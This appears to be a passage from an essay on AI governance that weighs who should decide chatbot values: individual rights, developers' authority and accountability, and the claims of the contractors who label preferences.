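A right can protect them where extra votes would not. Gabriel describes rights as claims that individuals hold against the group, which "resist aggregation", so no amount of amusement could outweigh a serious enough wrong. But it is hard to decide which claims qualify. Baum points out that many people hold *protected values*, which they refuse to trade for anything. One person may think that a chatbot must never mock a disability, and another that it must never censor a joke. If designers treat both values as absolute, no reply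 to the best man will satisfy everyone, but if they limit how much each counts, they misrepresent what both people believe. Comparing what each side would lose is more workable. The best man can easily find another joke, while the groom would have to sit through this one in front of everybody he knows.

A separate model for each person would settle differences of taste, but not a conflict like the one between the landlord and his tenant, because the tenant has no setting to change. The InstructGPT researchers suggested that different groups could use models trained on their own preferences, but added that these models might still affect wider society.

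This suggests personal choice within shared limits, which is close to what both Gabriel and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want. People would still disagree about where the limits should be. Gabriel doubts that each country can set them alone, since some governments are oppressive and AI may be as hard to divide along borders as the internet. But global limits would need wider agreement, so they would probably cover less.

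### The developer's claim to decide

A company can argue that the decision should be its own, and Coyne gives two reasons. First, the chatbot talks to people in the company's name, so the company has an interest in protecting its own reputation and perhaps its freedom of speech. Second, others can hold the company responsible. If a representative panel makes the decisions, nobody takes responsibility for harm, because the company can say that it had no right to interfere and each panel member can say that they cast only one vote.

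The argument from reputation works well for style. Nobody outside the company has a moral claim to decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, and users who dislike the tone can switch to another chatbot. The argument works less well when a company's choices affect people who are not its customers, or when so many people depend on a system that switching is difficult.

Being responsible for a system does not by itself entitle a company to decide how the system should behave. Surgeons are responsible for their operations but still need the patient's consent, and a company can likewise be fully responsible for a system while following limits that other people set. Accountability also requires somebody with the power to demand an explanation and impose a penalty. If no court, regulator or customer can do so, the company is accountable only in name, and the people its system affects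 have little protection.

On balance, the developer has a good claim to decide matters of taste and product design, and a duty to answer for the whole system. It has a much weaker claim to decide alone how the system treats people who never agreed to its terms. A panel that the developer creates may need the developer's consent to have authority over it, but a legislature can limit what the developer does to others without its consent.

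### What labellers are owed

Labellers help shape a system that may apply their judgements to replies they never see. Bachmann and colleagues endorse earlier criticism that people who supply data for AI typically lack recognition, pay and meaningful influence over the terms on which they take part. The criticism covers everyone whose online reviews or answers to image puzzles become training data, many of whom do not know they have contributed. Preference labellers know they are working, and companies pay them, so their complaint is mainly about recognition and influence.

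Helping to make a system does not give labellers the right to control it, just as helping to build a school does not give a bricklayer the right to set its curriculum. If 40 contractors could claim a special say over a chatbot because they did the work, they would have more power than millions of people with at least as much at stake. Coyne also denies that a lone labeller has authority merely because she is a labeller. The labeller has the same claim to a say over the finished system as anyone else it affects.

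Her work gives her other claims besides fair pay and decent conditions, and these depend on her role. If a company wants her to apply its judgement rather than her own, it should tell her so. She may think the stammer joke is cruel but have to mark it acceptable because company policy allows it. Her answer then reflects the company's standard, and the company should not later present it as what people prefer. She should also be able to decline such a task without losing her job, because she may be required to reward something she finds seriously wrong.

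If the company wants a labeler's judgement as evidence, it owes her the conditions for an honest answer, including permission to say that she is unsure or disagrees with the majority. It asked her because she might know something the designers don't, so dismissing her for differing from them would be unfair and self-defeating. If the company says she has authority, it should tell her what she is deciding and what will happen to the result, and it should not quietly overrule her.

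Labellers also have a claim not to be blamed for decisions they had no power to make. When OpenAI's researchers said that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, they acknowledged their influence on how the model behaved. A company that describes its chatbot's values simply as "human preferences" hides its own part in choosing them and makes a few dozen contractors look responsible.
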